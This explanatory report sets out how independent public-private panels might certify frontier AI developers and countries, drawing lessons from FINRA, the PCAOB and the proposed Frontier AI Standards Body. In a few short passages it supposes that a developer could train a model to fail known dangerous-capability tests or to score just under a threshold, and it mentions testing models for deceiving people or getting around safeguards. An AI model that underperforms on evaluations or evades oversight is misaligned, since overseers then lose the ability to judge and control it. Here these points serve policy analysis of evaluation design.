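# Independent public-private expert panels for certifying AI developers and countries

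## What it means to certify an AI developer or a country

Certification is a formal finding by an outside body that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated criteria. Aircraft and medical devices need some form of it before they can be sold. Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed certifying frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few have proposed certifying countries as well. In one version, a panel of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, independent of those they judge, could grant, refuse or withdraw certification. No existing body certifies both AI developers and countries, so anyone designing one has to borrow from financial regulation, aviation and other fields where outsiders already do part of this work.

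Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it in three weeks. Its staff have tested whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they think it is safe enough to sell. The company's home country has an AI law and a small office to enforce it. The company asks a panel to certify the model. The country asks the same panel to certify its oversight, so that other governments will accept it as adequate and its companies can sell abroad without a new inspection in every market. The panel could easily grant one request and refuse the other, because a company can be careful even where the law is weak, or careless where it is good.

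### Who does what

A standard-setter decides what counts as safe enough. An assessor gathers evidence and tests it against the standard, and a certifier reads the results and grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditor checks that the assessor is competent and independent enough to do the work. An enforcer imposes consequences when a developer fails.

In older industries, different organisations often do these jobs. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the product of two years of discussion among academics, companies and non-profits, describes the usual arrangement, in which certification bodies work from published standards and an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, vouches for the certification bodies. The group worried most about the standards. Draft AI standards set out how companies should make and record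 decisions, but not whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. The group's members thought technical committees shouldn't decide that, and wanted governments to do it first.

One body can do several of these jobs, which affects how much people should trust its certificates. FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers under government supervision, writes rules, examines firms and punishes them. Its examiners can use what they learn to revise the rules, but the examinations also miss whatever the rules overlook. An assessor that writes its own standard can favour the tests it already knows how to run. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies has a reason to pass them.

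Under a bill in the New York State Assembly, a state office would act mainly as an accreditor. It would accredit private verifiers, which several US proposals call independent verification organizations (IVOs), and could revoke their accreditation. It would also set how much access developers must give verifiers, and could bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a time after they leave. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single new body to handle both accreditation and funding. Its reason is that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they pick. This slightly overstates the problem, because government institutes also test models, but the complaint about companies picking the vendors is fair.

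### What can carry a certificate

The standards document *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists systems, data, design, claims, organisations and persons as things an assessor may examine, but not countries. Proposals for AI certification would certify a model, a company's practices, or a country's regulation.

For a model, the evidence is mostly test results. Assessors run benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and attack the model to see whether they can make it produce something harmful. Their level of access matters a lot. In black-box testing, an assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, much as a customer would. In white-box testing, the assessor can also inspect the model's internal workings. Gray-box testing falls between the two.

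An assessor can read a company's documents to learn how it identifies risks, who has the authority to stop a launch and what staff would do in an emergency, then interview people to find out whether practice matches the documents. Assessing security requires inspecting buildings and networks, because someone who steals a copy of a model can use it without the company's safeguards.

Jurisdictional certification means certifying a country's system of regulation instead of its companies one by one. The text of the law is easy to assess, but a panel would also want to know the regulator's budget, its technical staff, its powers to enter and inspect, and how often it has used them. A single finding would cover every developer under that government, including companies that do not exist yet, though the panel might never see a model.

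A certificate for one model on one day can soon be out of date, because the developer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter a week later. Even an unchanged model can score differently on a second test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that changes to the prompts in a test can shift the results significantly, and that nobody can list in advance all the capabilities that might do harm. It cites a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, that its evaluations could not provide "certification" or yet give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

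The criteria also become outdated. Many proposals cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so this threshold has to keep changing. One recommendation in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is to revisit it every couple of months.

The tests are also better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot perform a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer hard biology questions may still be of no use to a novice who wants to make a weapon. A panel that gets the second kind of result needs a rule about the burden of proof, and the researchers in the review disagree about it. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and so looks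 for tests dramatic enough to persuade them. Certification follows Miotti and Wasil's approach almost by definition, since the applicant has to earn the certificate.

There is a good argument for certifying practices, because a company's habits of testing, securing and holding back models carry over to its next model and change more slowly than the models do. But staff can follow every step of a procedure and still miss an important capability, so a panel that checked only practices would be vouching for systems it knew little about. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require audits of models, information security and governance.

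### How much power a panel has

Panels can differ enormously in authority while their members do the same work. Five levels run from the weakest to the strongest:

| Authority | What the panel may do | What a bad finding costs a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Report to the developer or to a government | Nothing, unless somebody chooses to act |
| Publish findings | Put its results before the public | Reputation, perhaps customers |
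| Certify | Grant, refuse or withdraw a formal finding | Whatever buyers, insurers or courts attach to the certificate |
| Control market access | Decide whether a product may go on sale | The sales |
| Order a halt | Stop the training or use of a model | The project |

To issue certificates, a panel must set a pass mark, whereas a panel that only publishes its findings can leave the verdict to readers. Certification also depends on demand. The Certification Working Group found little demand for AI certification in 2024 and argued that certifiers would not invest without it. A law that requires a certificate before sale creates demand immediately, but it also gives the certifier control over what can be sold, so its errors can keep good products off the market or let bad ones on. The power to halt applies earlier, while a system is still being developed. Scholefield and colleagues propose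 giving this power to an international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models.

A panel can do less on its own against a country than against a developer. It can advise a government, publish a verdict and withdraw a certificate, but only other countries can close their markets to that country, and an order to halt would bind only states that had agreed by treaty to obey it.

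A common complaint about the testing that AI companies now invite is that it has little authority. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights non-profit, said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports this remark and her warning about the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

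### Why mix public and private experts

The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that built it. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, its members' internal teams usually assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Members may bring in outsiders "where appropriate" to confirm the results or add independence and expertise. This reasonably reflects who has the knowledge, but it also lets a developer with a product to sell decide when outside review is appropriate.

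Governments have the standing to decide what risks the public should bear, but they lack the experts to supervise certification. The Certification Working Group judges that too few people already understand both AI and certification, and governments without a budget to hire and train more will struggle to supervise anybody. Public bodies can also come under pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is a nominally independent division of the US Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November 2026, the White House had recently asked officials there to report informally to a White House office.

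A panel that mixes industry and government members is meant to offset the weaknesses of each. An engineer from industry may recognise a test that a model can game, and a civil servant has no stock options that depend on the result. But a badly designed panel could combine industry's conflicts of interest with government's shortage of technical expertise, and the presence of both sides would then only make its certificates look more trustworthy than they are.

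### Choosing between public and private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to divide the work. It splits any audit into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. It then examines who performs each task in nine industries, mostly in the United States, and what those industries have in common.

For each industry they rated features that make auditing demanding, such as how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They also rated market concentration, the rarity of the skills and public attention. Each feature scored 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, and the averages came out like this:

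| Case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear power plants | 2.66 |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Securities products | 1.5 |
| Annual reports of public companies | 1.43 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

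Public bodies did more of the auditing where the stakes were high and the market was concentrated. In aviation, they take a large part in collecting the evidence, judging it, and judging the auditors. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor. The first is to assess criticality. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive and the claims are expensive to verify, the audit needs an independent auditor, meaning a public body or one that a public body appoints. The second is to assess efficiency: who has the staff, skills and access or could build them soonest, and how many audits there will be. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both assessments.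 A private auditor that the audited company selects has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again, whereas one that the government appoints earns its next contract by doing good work.

Applied to AI, this logic means that public bodies would take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially white-box and gray-box tests for dangers to national security. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks. For the sensitive tests, the paper also describes a possible team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the AI company itself. Such a team would know the model well, but it could hardly count as an independent panel because it would include the company's own managers.

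The government side would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, according to what the paper describes as a first, simplistic estimate. The paper counts about 1,800 auditing staff at the US public body for aviation and 1,200 for medical devices, but fewer than 30 for radio devices. It scales figures like these to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

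The logic describes who audits what, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. Heavy public involvement in aviation, for example, might reflect good design or historical circumstance. A bigger difficulty is that the score for advanced AI ranges from just above securities to beyond nuclear cybersecurity. Two people who accept every step can therefore reach opposite conclusions about who should test a frontier model because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Where they agree that the danger is high, the case studies support not letting the developer choose its assessor.

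### Conditions for useful assessment

An evaluator that is formally separate from an AI company can still depend on it. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by over 100 researchers and practitioners, sets conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods and the access they had. A company should also bring in several organisations and let them disagree in public.

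Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the forum's more detailed rules leave large gaps. The rules' employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and they have no remedy for an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being let back in. The worry about future access applies to any panel that depends on a developer's goodwill, which is a reason to give panels a legal right to inspect.

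According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain hard to build, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most. In September 2026, CDT set out eight factors that it considers necessary for effective assessment. Its argument for them in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* starts with how a scheme can fail: assessors may overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or end up protecting AI companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

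## How FINRA and the PCAOB oversee brokers and auditors

Almost every US brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Each body can admit a firm, inspect it and take away its right to do the work, which has much the same effect as certification, though neither body calls it that. Both are legally private non-profit corporations, and both answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Brokers help to run FINRA, but Congress designed the PCAOB so that auditors could not run it.

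### FINRA's board and budget

US law classes FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation because it makes and enforces rules for its own industry. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them.

FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. A FINRA by-law, *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. They do so by only one seat and make up exactly half of the board. The current chair comes from the brokerage Raymond James.

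Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small, mid-size and large firms. The board appoints the other governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes, so no government official chooses any of them. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but may have had one in the past. Two of the eleven current public governors are former executives of the brokerages Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley, and three used to hold senior posts at securities regulators.

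PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, complains in its *FINRA Governance Review* that public governors often arrive after long careers in the securities industry, and that few are known mainly as advocates for investors. Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds* reported that PIABA had concerns about five of the 13 public governors at the time. These lawyers have their own interest in a tougher FINRA, but the rule does allow people from the industry to become public governors. Reserving seats for the public on an AI panel would achieve little if someone could leave a developer one year and fill a public seat the next.

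Brokers provide most of FINRA's funding, and none comes from taxpayers. FINRA had $1,663 million in operating revenue in 2025, of which 60% came from regulatory fees, 23% from charges for services such as licensing exams, and 17% from contract work such as monitoring trading for stock exchanges. The main regulatory fees rise with a firm's income and with the volume of trading. A broker that dislikes FINRA's findings cannot take its fees to a more lenient rival, so this arrangement is much safer than one where each firm hires its own assessor. But the industry can still press for lower fees as a group. In 2025 the board returned $150 million to member firms in rebates, about twice what FINRA imposed in fines.

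FINRA's 2025 fines came to $74.2 million. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its operating budget assumes no fines and nobody's pay depends on them. FINRA spends the money on projects such as better software for examiners, staff training and investor education.

### Rules and examinations

To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. In June 2022, for example, FINRA asked to show the public which firms it had placed under special restrictions. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2023) allowed this eight months later. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, examine its work, hear appeals against its penalties and remove its officers for serious misconduct. Congress's auditors, in turn, review how well the SEC supervises FINRA.

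FINRA chooses firms for routine examinations according to risk. It carried out 970 of these in 2025, covering fewer than a third of its members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific concern, such as a complaint. Examiners can demand records and testimony from any member, and FINRA can bar someone from the industry for refusing. Examiners report problems to the firm, which can respond. FINRA may then accept the firm's remedy, issue a warning or pass the case to its enforcement staff. It keeps examination reports confidential, so outsiders usually learn of a problem only if it leads to discipline.

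Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. For example, FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026) reports that the brokerage Ameriprise agreed to a $450,000 fine and about $994,000 in restitution to customers. FINRA found that Ameriprise had poorly supervised advice to exchange certain variable annuities, a kind of retirement investment, and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. If a firm refuses to settle, a hearing panel that can include people from other brokerages decides the case. The firm can appeal to a higher FINRA body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

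| FINRA's work in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine examinations of firms | 970 |
| Examinations and investigations for a specific cause | more than 6,500 |
| Cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement | 1,729 |
| Disciplinary actions | 431 |
| People suspended | 235 |
| People barred | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |

The number of disciplinary actions comes from an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, reported in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Actions fell 22% from 552 in 2024, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, slightly above FINRA's own total for fines. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall in cases over the past decade.

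FINRA removes people from the industry far more often than it removes firms, though it sometimes does both. *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FINRA expelled a New York broker and barred its co-founders over claims that they had traded excessively in customers' accounts to generate revenue. Large brokers are usually fined. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some of them find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a column about a plan to copy FINRA for AI, reports both his remark and Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favours the brokers who fund it. FINRA responds that it bases each fine on the facts of the case and on published guidelines, and that members contribute expertise it would otherwise lack. This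 doesn't really address Bennett's point about whether the fines are big enough.

### The "restricted" label

FINRA's Rule 4111 provides the best record of how it assesses a whole firm. The rule applies to brokerage firms with far more signs of misconduct than others of their size. FINRA can label such a firm "restricted", limit what it does, and make it lock money in a separate account, partly so that customers who win claims against it can collect. Since June 2023, FINRA has been able to show the label on BrokerCheck, the public database where investors look up brokers.

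The assessment starts with arithmetic. For each type of event, staff calculate

rate = number of events ÷ number of people registered with the firm in the past year.

Five rates cover decided and pending cases against the firm or its brokers, and dismissals and internal reviews at the brokers' previous firms. The sixth is the share of brokers who recently worked at a firm that FINRA had expelled. A firm meets the initial test if at least two rates reach the threshold for its size and it has had at least two events in five years. One of those rates must measure decided cases or ties to expelled firms, so pending accusations alone are not enough. For a firm with 10 to 19 brokers, the threshold for decided cases against brokers is 0.20, so a firm with ten brokers would reach it with two cases.

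The hearing decision in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026) traces one firm through the process. FINRA took its annual snapshot on June 1, 2025, and counted three decided and four pending events involving the firm's brokers. Staff must then check whether the count is misleading, perhaps because two complaints concern the same matter. A firm that meets the test for the first time may also leave the process by dismissing brokers within 30 business days. For firms that remain, staff set a maximum deposit meant to be large enough to change the firm's behaviour without putting it out of business. They then meet the firm, which must rebut a presumption that it should receive the label and have to make the full deposit.

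In February 2026 FINRA told Reid & Rudiger that it was a restricted firm and had to set aside $133,000. The firm asked for a hearing a week later, arguing that staff had misapplied the rule and that the deposit would cause hardship. A FINRA hearing officer heard two days of testimony in April. On June 29 he upheld the restricted-firm designation and the deposit, and ordered the firm to pay the costs of the hearing. The process took almost 13 months from the snapshot, which is longer than an AI company might keep the same model on sale.

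About two weeks later, a different hearing officer sent a similar case back to staff. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), she wrote that staff had set the firm's deposit at $1,135,000 and then raised it to $1,851,000 without explanation. A software error had pulled in data from the wrong financial quarters. Staff had also used a scoring method that is not in the rule and that the firm could not see before the meeting where it was supposed to defend itself. She told staff to check their figures, consider every factor in the rule, explain their conclusions, and give the firm another meeting if it still met the test. FINRA caught its own mistake, but only after a firm with lawyers had paid for a four-day hearing. Developers will make the same complaint about any AI panel that grades them with a formula they cannot see.

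FINRA seemed not to have used the label for a long time before these cases. Nine months after FINRA began the process, SLCG Economic Consulting, which often provides expert witnesses for investors, checked nearly 3,400 active brokers on BrokerCheck and found no restricted firms (Rozen, 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*). SLCG also reviewed public records of complaints, regulatory cases and ties to expelled firms. Kahn reports that it found FINRA had labelled no firm in the first year of this power, although at least 13 appeared to qualify.

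A FINRA spokesperson told Rozen that the evaluation "is ongoing" and would not say whether it had restricted any firms. FINRA had said in *Regulatory Notice 21-34* that it wanted the rule to make firms improve before they received the label. Rozen reports that in 2022 some firms began to change whom they hired and to dismiss brokers with marks on their records, to stay below the threshold. A lack of labels could therefore mean that the threat of one was changing firms' behaviour. SLCG also could not see which events FINRA's staff had excluded, so some of the 13 may have had a good defence. But dismissed brokers can look for work elsewhere, and customers got no warning from the label, which FINRA had created to warn them. The rule may also do little about the biggest firms. When FINRA tested its criteria on 2019 data, 45 firms met them, and none was large.

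### The PCAOB's board and levy

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another's work, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. Ho reports in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* that the current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, still starts by asking why the board exists.

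The Act requires five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be present or former certified public accountants. The board therefore always includes people who know how to audit but keeps them in the minority, which is a stronger safeguard than FINRA's majority of one. If the chair is one of the two accountants, he or she must not have practiced for at least five years. No member may share in an accounting firm's profits or take payments from one, apart from fixed retirement payments. The SEC appoints the members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

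The PCAOB's money comes mainly from listed companies, which pay a levy in proportion to their market value. Brokers pay a smaller share to cover the inspection of their auditors, and accounting firms pay only registration and annual fees. The SEC approves the budget, which is about $362 million for 2026, roughly 9% less than in 2025. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students. An AI panel could copy this by charging the businesses that buy AI services instead of the developers it inspects, though those businesses would be harder to identify than listed companies.

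### A PCAOB inspection

Each year the PCAOB inspects every accounting firm that audits more than 100 listed companies. It inspects the others at least once every three years. Beckstead and Watts, a small firm in Nevada, was on the three-year schedule when inspectors reviewed it in 2004. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly the ones that look risky, and concentrate on the hardest parts of each. They read the auditors' working papers, question the people who did the work and put their concerns in writing so that the firm can reply. The firm can also comment on a draft of the report before publication.

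The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes serious failings in individual audits but does not name the companies audited. Criticisms of an audit firm's system of quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to act quickly, but investors may never learn about a weakness that lasted for years. The PCAOB published a critical report on the audit firm Beckstead and Watts and opened a formal investigation. The firm responded by challenging the board's constitutionality in a case that reached the Supreme Court.

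After an investigation, the PCAOB can fine a firm, suspend it or cancel its registration, and it can bar individuals from working for registered firms. The SEC can review and change these penalties. In 2024 the PCAOB imposed its largest penalty so far, fining KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating on internal training tests and false statements to investigators. Disciplinary proceedings normally stay secret until they end, so a company may not know that the PCAOB has charged its auditor.

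Inspections also depend on firms not knowing what inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG in the United States obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. They then went back over the working papers for some of those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case that also covered cheating on training tests. An AI developer that learned in advance which dangerous tasks an assessor would test could train its model to fail them, so a panel would need to keep its test questions secret.

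### What inspectors have found

PCAOB staff publish the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. It rose from 34% in 2021 to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The share varies even more between individual firms. In the 2022 inspections, it was 46% at EY and 9% at PwC.

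Inspectors look for risky audits, and an auditor can do too little checking on accounts that happen to be accurate, so these numbers do not mean that a third or more of US company accounts are wrong. It is also hard to tell whether the rise to 2023 reflected worse audits or stricter inspectors. Still, failings of this kind remained common after more than 15 years of inspections.

EY kept its registration, as firms with such results normally do. A company comparing auditors can therefore learn very little from registration but quite a lot from the published failure rates. An AI panel that issued certificates but kept its test results secret would withhold the more useful information from buyers.

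The PCAOB has also come close to judging countries. A 2020 US law required it to determine whether foreign governments were blocking its inspections, and required the SEC to ban trading in the affected companies if the obstruction lasted several years. In December 2021 the board found that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. China then agreed to give it access, and the board withdrew the finding a year later. Inspectors faulted seven of the first eight audits they reviewed there. The 2021 finding concerned access, not the quality of Chinese regulation, so it was much narrower than jurisdictional certification. It still led China to grant access because the United States could close its stock exchanges to the companies.

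### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision, so the board remains a separate body and keeps its powers to inspect and punish. *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan* (Cohn, 2026) lists Logothetis, George Botic, Mark Calabria and Steven Laughton as members in July 2026. *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the fifth member, Kyle Hauptman, took his oath in August.

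In August, the PCAOB's new board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November, it created five specialist enforcement units to strengthen its investigations, according to Prickett (2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

The PCAOB's biggest plan is to change how it inspects audit firms. Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) describes a proposed move from inspections centred on individual audits towards ones that draw more on each firm's system of quality control. The basis would be a new standard, QC 1000, which requires firms to design such a system around their own risks and reassess it every year. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, the board was also considering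 narrow revisions to the standard after complaints that parts of it cost more than expected.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments to find risky clients. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he said this could mean inspecting more individual audits. It could reduce the time inspectors spend on low-risk work, but the assessments will not show them risks that the firms missed.

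The board has asked outsiders for advice on the change through its Inspections Modernization Council. The council has up to 12 unpaid members, who do not represent their employers, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* (2026). In August the board published materials from the council's summer meetings, so the public can at least see what staff are proposing (PCAOB, 2026).

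### Legal limits on private regulators

Beckstead and Watts sued the PCAOB together with the Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group that opposed the new rules. They argued that the President had too little control over people who wield government power. Congress had called the PCAOB private, but both sides agreed that it was part of the government under the Constitution. The 2002 Act let the SEC dismiss a board member only for serious failings. The Supreme Court assumed that the President, in turn, could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause.

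In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court ruled 5–4 that combining these two layers of protection was unconstitutional. It removed the inner layer and left the rest of the PCAOB in place. The dissenting justices warned that the reasoning could threaten many other officials with similar job protection.

The SEC can now dismiss board members at will, and it used this power to remove the chair, William Duhnke, in 2021. His successor, Erica Williams, left in 2025 after the SEC's new chair asked her to go. The PCAOB's members are well insulated from auditors but not from changes of government. Anyone who gives an AI panel federal powers would have to expect the same, even if its founding law set fixed terms for its members.

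FINRA raises a different problem, because the courts have generally treated it as private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for others. Four years later, the Court accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let a private company help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency kept control of the decisions. Under these rulings, a private body may do much of the work if a government agency makes the final decisions.

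FINRA's rule-making fits this fairly well, but its power to expel firms did not. A FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, had abused its customers, including by charging them $5,000 a month to keep an account. FINRA ordered Alpine to stop, later accused it of disobeying, and sought to expel it through a fast procedure. Alpine argued in court that if FINRA was private, it had too much power without government control, and that if it was really part of the government, its officials had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

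FINRA pointed out that the SEC could review an expulsion and put it on hold. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that this was probably not enough, because an expulsion could take effect at once and destroy the firm before the SEC had ruled. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue and did not decide the argument about appointments. One judge would have stopped the whole case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

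This ruling was preliminary, so a later court could disagree. But a private AI panel that could shut a developer out of the market would be wise to let a public agency review each decision before it took effect. Because that takes time, the law would also need to specify whether the developer could keep selling the model during the review.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A brokerage owner cited that ruling against FINRA, and also argued that a private body could not punish someone who had never joined it. A federal appeals court rejected the second argument because he controlled a member firm. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* reports that the judges did not decide the jury question because he had not raised it with the SEC first,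 but the majority thought he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial. If a later court agrees, a private body that wants to fine a company for fraud may first have to persuade a jury.

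## The proposed Frontier AI Standards Body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His Frontier AI Standards Body would test the most capable models before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but models would later have to pass the tests before entering the US market. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan from the Treasury. Hassabis spends only seven paragraphs on the body, so much of its design is still open.

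### The executive order of June 2026

The US government was already working on a voluntary review. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design one. The review covers only a model's ability to break into computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are skilled enough at this to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order gives officials no authority to create a mandatory licence.

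On August 4, the White House went through a draft of the process with several technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how good the review is.

That summer the government also intervened twice in much less voluntary ways. In June it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the action against Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call" and offered his plan as a more systematic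 alternative.

### One model's path through the review

Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish AI models for anyone to download. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority and that some should have won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Industry and government would also have seats. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for a lot of computing. Hassabis doesn't say how many members there would be, who would appoint them or how long they would serve. He also doesn't define "independent", although many leading computer scientists have worked for an AI company or own shares in one.

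Before releasing a model, a developer would need to know whether it counts as frontier, which depends on its scores on benchmarks that the body chooses and keeps updating. Unlike a computation threshold, this test would cover a high-scoring model trained with little computation. But Hassabis doesn't say who would run the benchmarks, and a developer that wanted to escape the review could train its model to score just below the threshold. He expects companies to want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", which is plausible for a start-up looking for investors but less so for a company with a launch date to protect. If updates to the benchmarks raise the threshold as models improve, a model as dangerous as today's best may also be exempt in two years because others have overtaken it.

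The developer then submits the model up to 30 days before release, so submitting it three days before would also comply. Kahn describes the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a far stricter rule. Hassabis doesn't specify whether testers would get black-box or white-box access, or whether they could try a version without safeguards. Because the review is tied to release, a company could use a model internally for months without showing it to anyone outside.

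During September, the body tests the model, working with federal agencies and the government's National Laboratories where national security is involved. It tests for hacking, biological threats and other serious risks, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets around its safeguards when working on its own. Hassabis would also check for good practices, such as putting digital watermarks in AI-generated images and keeping the model's reasoning readable by humans, but it isn't clear whether a model could fail for lacking a watermark. The body would update its tests about every quarter. If a new set arrives on October 1, the developer will want to know which set applies.

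At first, the body would consult developers on the tests. Hassabis wants it to build its own secret tests later, because a company can train a model to do well on questions the company has already seen. Until then, developers could cheat in the way KPMG tried to when it obtained the PCAOB's inspection lists.

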